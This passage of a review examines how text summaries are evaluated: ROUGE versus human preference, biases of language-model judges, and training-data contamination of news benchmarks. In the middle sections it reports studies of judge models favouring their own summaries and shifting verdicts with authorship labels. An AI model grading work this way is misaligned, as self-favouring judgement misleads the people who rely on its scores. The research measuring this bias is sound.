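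For each article, three people picked the best and worst summaries based on what they would like to see while browsing the web. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones. BRIO's was best for 36% and 20%, and T0's for 8% and 30%. The vote for GPT-3 was unanimous on fewer than 30% of the articles.

GPT-3's CNN summaries averaged about 68 words, against 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0. Readers often favour longer summaries, so GPT-3 had an advantage that may be unrelated to quality.

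BRIO was at a disadvantage on the BBC articles because it was trained on XSum articles without their opening sentence. When given complete articles, it produced very poor outputs about 30% of the time, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". Goyal and colleagues replaced these outputs where they could, sometimes by deleting the article's first sentence. Readers still chose BRIO as worst for 56% of the BBC articles, often because of false or misleading statements.

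To compare ROUGE scores, they ran the systems on 500 articles from each of four older test sets. The table shows ROUGE-1.

| Test set | PEGASUS | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 | Did T0 train on this dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 34.85 | 38.49 | 35.06 | 31.86 | Yes |
| Daily Mail | 45.77 | 49.27 | 42.97 | 38.68 | Yes |
| XSum | 47.97 | 49.66 | 44.20 | 28.78 | Yes |
| Newsroom | 39.21 | – | 25.64 | 27.44 | No |

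Researchers had generally trusted ROUGE gaps of five points or more. Here GPT-3 scores 7 to 21 points below BRIO, yet readers preferred GPT-3's summaries. The readers saw different articles from those used for the ROUGE scores, however.

The T0 column helps explain why. T0 has higher ROUGE scores than GPT-3 on the three datasets it trained on, by as much as 15 points (on XSum), and a lower score on the one it didn't train on. If ROUGE measured general skill at summarising, T0's lead shouldn't depend so closely on its training data.

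A fine-tuned system learns everything predictable about the references: their length, how much they copy, which details they include and even their faults. Any of these habits that produces a matching word raises the ROUGE score. The summaries of the 2022 articles show this imitation. About 12% of the words in BRIO's summaries were novel for CNN articles and 25% for BBC articles, a gap that matches the difference between its two training sets. GPT-3's share was 16% for both sources.

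GPT-3 and ChatGPT both have their largest ROUGE deficits on XSum, where the references are BBC introductions. A reader who wants the news has no reason to value the conventions of these introductions, and may dislike some of them.

Metrics that don't use a reference also failed. Several rated GPT-3's summaries less factual than the fine-tuned systems' on every dataset except XSum, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found an error in GPT-3's summaries. Researchers had trained some of these metrics, including FactCC, with references as examples of good summaries, and had tested others only on older systems, which made different mistakes.

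### How a language model grades a summary

An LLM judge gets a prompt containing the source, one or more summaries and some criteria. It may give each summary a mark, choose the better of two or rank several. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, use the probabilities behind the answer instead of the answer alone:

rating = Σ k × P(k), summed over the marks k from 1 to 5

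preference for A = ½ × [P(A chosen when A comes first) + P(A chosen when A comes second)]

If a judge chooses summary A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, its preference for A is the average, 0.6. The difference, also 0.6, measures the effect of order.

If the prompt also includes a reference, the language model can credit a paraphrase that ROUGE would miss, such as "smugglers profit from desperate migrants", but a summary still loses marks for leaving out whatever the reference writer happened to choose. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) describes the same effect in people who mark summaries by their similarity to a reference.

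Without a reference, the judge has to decide from the source what matters and what is true. *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) splits this work among six models. For a given quality, such as faithfulness, five of them separately mark the faulty passages in a summary, explain each fault, rate its severity and give an overall grade on a five-step scale. The score is the average of the five grades, and the sixth model merges the explanations into one list.

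On the QAGS collection, this method had a Kendall correlation of 0.63 with human judgements of accuracy on CNN/DailyMail and 0.53 on XSum, where ROUGE has almost no correlation. A judge can therefore detect unsupported content that word overlap misses, at least in that collection's summaries, which come from older systems.

### Effects of length and order

A judge that changes its choice when two summaries are shown in reverse order must be wrong at least once, because the order doesn't affect which summary is better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used this to test judges without human ratings. Four open-weight models summarised 200 *Guardian* science articles from the second half of 2025, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs.

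At first, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Zarei and colleagues then made the models revise their summaries until each was close to 10% of the article's length. The average difference in length fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the comparisons.

However, *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023) reports that GPT-4 strongly favored shorter summaries when it scored them one at a time.

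With length controlled, the order of the summaries had a large effect on the judges' choices. Judges tended to favour the summary next to the article in the prompt, which was the first when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of the pairs and the second in both orders for 1%.

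The remedies that worked best together were letting the judge answer "equal" and making it write an analysis of each summary before comparing them on a single criterion. The table shows the share of comparisons in which changing the order of the summaries changed the answer.

| Judge | Simple choice, article first | Simple choice, article last | Both remedies, article first | Both remedies, article last |
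|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 45.9% | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 48.6% | 18.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 23.7% | 11.4% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 32.7% | 18.1% | 13.0% |

The paper reports that the remedies reduce disagreement by 44–65% relative to judging one criterion at a time without them. Compared with a simple choice, they help in seven of the eight cases but make GPT-4o-mini less consistent in the eighth.

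They also make judges much less decisive. A simple choice gave the same winner in both orders for 47–76% of pairs, compared with only 9–29% for the combined method. Most of the remaining answers were "equal" both times. That may be right when two summaries are similar, but nobody asked people whether these summaries were equally good.

Offering "equal" as an answer without the analysis often made the judges less consistent, because a judge might pick a winner in one order and call the pair equal in the other. Even with both the "equal" option and the analysis, swapping the order changed the answer in a median of 43% of comparisons on informativeness, against 4% on fluency. The judges were therefore least reliable on the choice of content, which is central to summarising.

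### Poor references or biased judges?

The *Guardian* study compared only machine summaries. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared machine summaries with references for articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum. Nine language models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters made over 94,000 judgements, each time choosing "the best summary" of two. Fang and colleagues showed the models every pair in both orders and counted a win only if a model picked the same summary both times.

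Each of the nine judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest judge preferred the machine summary more strongly when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one (measured by an average of ROUGE and BLEU scores). When the two summaries were similar, judges more often chose by position. The pattern held even for summaries by a model with a billion parameters.

To control for length, the team used only articles whose references had 95 to 105 words. That left 286 articles from CNN/DailyMail, where references average about half that length. A 100-word set of highlights is probably a long list of separate points, which may read worse than a typical reference.

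Fang and colleagues interpret the results as a bias towards machine text, but poor references could also explain them. A good judge would also reject poor references, and a machine summary might be better the less it resembled them. Overlap alone cannot separate the two explanations. The preference is weaker when the texts are similar, but this doesn't separate them either, since any judge would find similar texts harder to tell apart.

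Human ratings give some support to the view that the references are poor. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues' readers also rated the references below most machine summaries on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and a bias peculiar to language models can't explain their ratings. However, the references in their sample were of ordinary length, and even if language models and people agree on which summaries are better, the models' scores may exaggerate or understate the difference.

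There is evidence that language models are biased when they judge their own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of 1,000 articles from each dataset. If two models judged only quality and agreed about it, their preferences for their own summaries over each other's would add up to 1. The sum was higher for every pair, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries.

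All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human, but no human judges made this comparison, so the models' preference can't be checked against theirs. Reversing the order of the summaries also changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

GPT-4 could often recognise its own summaries, and further training to recognise their own summaries made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 prefer them more. Swapping the authorship labels reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preferences on XSum, but had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail. Labels hardly mattered when the summaries were identical. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave judges 1,000 such pairs with different labels, and they declined to choose at least 976 times.

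Later work suggests that much of the apparent self-preference is uncertainty. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than its rival's. They replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model and asked the judge again:

self-preference = P(judge chooses its own poor answer) − P(judge chooses another model's poor answer)

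Across nine datasets, including CNN/DailyMail and XSum, uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. But the replacement answer was also machine-written, so a judge that favored all machine writing equally would show no self-preference on this test and could still be biased against human writing.

A stronger test is whether judges ever prefer human summaries when readers do. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human references with summaries from five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its five datasets cover Chinese novels, news about scientific papers, groups of news articles on the same event, recorded academic talks and European Union law.

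Readers ranked the human summary above each model's in 66–90% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The models also ranked the summaries, though none ranked its own, and they placed the human summary higher in 70–95% of cases. Both groups rated the human summaries as more informative and faithful, while the models' summaries did relatively better on coherence.

So capable judges don't always prefer machine-written summaries. When the researchers also counted each model's scores for its own summaries, the human summaries still led on informativeness and faithfulness, but by less. On coherence, their 0.02-point lead over GPT-5.4 became a 0.13-point deficit. Self-preference could therefore change the outcome of close comparisons, but it didn't reverse the main result.

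The agreement between readers and judges may look stronger than it is. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test of agreement with experts, and the team later excluded raters who disagreed too much with the others. This probably removed some raters with different tastes as well as careless ones.

The judges in this study were also much larger models than Fang and colleagues' and had to mark four qualities before ranking the summaries. Any of these differences could help explain why the judges favoured the human summaries. Still, the results fit the view that poor references explain much of the preference for machine summaries on the older news datasets, and that judge bias has a smaller effect.

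The 100 pairs of freelance and model summaries from Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues would allow a more direct test. Readers split evenly on them, so a judge that chose the model's summary much more than half the time would have a preference that readers as a group don't share.

### Test articles in the training data

Language models learn from collections of web pages, which may include the articles and summaries later used to test them. The XSum reference appears directly above its source on a BBC page, and CNN puts its highlights on the same page as the article. A copy of either page can therefore contain a complete test pair. SAMSum's chats never appeared on a news site, so they are more likely to enter the training data through copies of the dataset.

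*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4, a large collection of web text used to train language models, for test data, including XSum's test summaries. Matches are a tiny part of such a collection, but the paper points out that a model could retrieve them instead of summarising.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so other studies look for signs of memorisation. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) measures how predictable a text is to a model:

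perplexity = exp[−(1 ÷ N) × Σ log P(wᵢ)]

N is the number of words or word pieces, and P(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to each one given those before it. A lower value means the text is more predictable. The study compared XSum with older BBC articles that were probably in the models' training data and with BBC articles from June 2023 that could not have been.

It found significant memorisation of XSum in every general-purpose model tested. For LLaMA-30B, XSum was even more predictable than the older BBC articles. New articles contain new names and events, which could explain part of the difference. The test also treated each article and its summary as one text, so it doesn't show that the models could recall the summary by itself.

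Memorising a test pair doesn't guarantee a high score, because the model also has to reproduce the reference when asked for a summary. GPT-3's ROUGE-1 of 28.78 on XSum, about 20 points below the fine-tuned systems, suggests that it seldom reproduced the references. Goyal and colleagues acknowledged that some of the older test pairs might have been in its training data, but saw no obvious difference in quality between its summaries of those articles and of the new ones.

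Other researchers have tried to measure the effect of contamination by introducing it deliberately. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to control their training data, which included CNN/DailyMail's test set. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) did similar experiments with CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum, including altered copies of the data that a search for exact matches could miss.

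Researchers can also screen test articles before using them. *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) checked each candidate for signs that any of six models had seen it, then sampled from those that passed. Too few passed for some language pairs, so the researchers included a few suspect articles, which made up less than 1% of the test set. Other models may still have seen the articles that passed.

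Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues commissioned 120 new human summaries so that no model could have seen them. The human summaries' lead over the models' in informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly on all five datasets. This rules out the models' having seen the references as the reason for the lead, but they may still have seen the source texts.

### What researchers use now

CNN/DailyMail and XSum are still used, but often to test something other than a summariser. In 2026, Fang and colleagues used CNN/DailyMail to study judges, and Roytburg and colleagues used both. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), which tries to reduce self-preference, includes XSum. Kartáč and colleagues used human ratings of summaries from both datasets to test a metric. XSum's unsupported facts make it useful for work on faithfulness, such as *PrefixNLI* and *Thomson*.

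Both datasets also still provide training data. Afzal and colleagues used them in 2025 to adapt a small language model to news. For this purpose, the references only have to be good enough to learn from, but the model may also learn their peculiarities.

Researchers still use SAMSum's everyday chats to compare language models, as in *Reasoning or Not?* and the 2026 tests by Zhou, Li and colleagues, which did not use its references. Papers were still reporting new Gigaword scores in 2022, but the recent studies of judges use longer news summaries, perhaps because an eight-word headline gives a judge little to assess.

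One alternative is to test summarisers on recent articles, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the text, but only until the next models train on it. Recent articles are also harder to share. Zarei and colleagues could release article identifiers, prompts, code and the judges' answers, but not their *Guardian* articles or the summaries. Anyone repeating the study has to collect the articles and generate new summaries.

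Another alternative to comparing summaries with references is to check them against their sources, but this can be unfair to writers who add useful background. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found this with SciNews, which pairs research papers with news articles about them. The papers alone supported an average of 69% of the claims in the human summaries, compared with 72–75% for the five models. When web pages also counted as evidence, the human summaries had a larger share of supported claims than the models' summaries. The journalists had explained the science with facts that the papers left out.

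Some researchers instead start from what a particular reader needs. Goyal and colleagues asked for summaries about one person or organisation in an article. Readers preferred GPT-3's summaries 70% of the time over those of a system built for the task. A reference summary of the whole article would be little help in scoring these, because the right content depends on the request.

LLM judges need the same information, but Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLJ Cards* that studies using them for summarisation rarely say what kind of summary they are evaluating or what it is for. The paper proposes a list of questions for researchers to answer, including who will use the results, how they chose the criteria and what harm a wrong score could do. An omission that hardly matters in a summary of book reviews could affect a patient's treatment in a summary of a medical record,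 so the same judge and prompt may not suit both.
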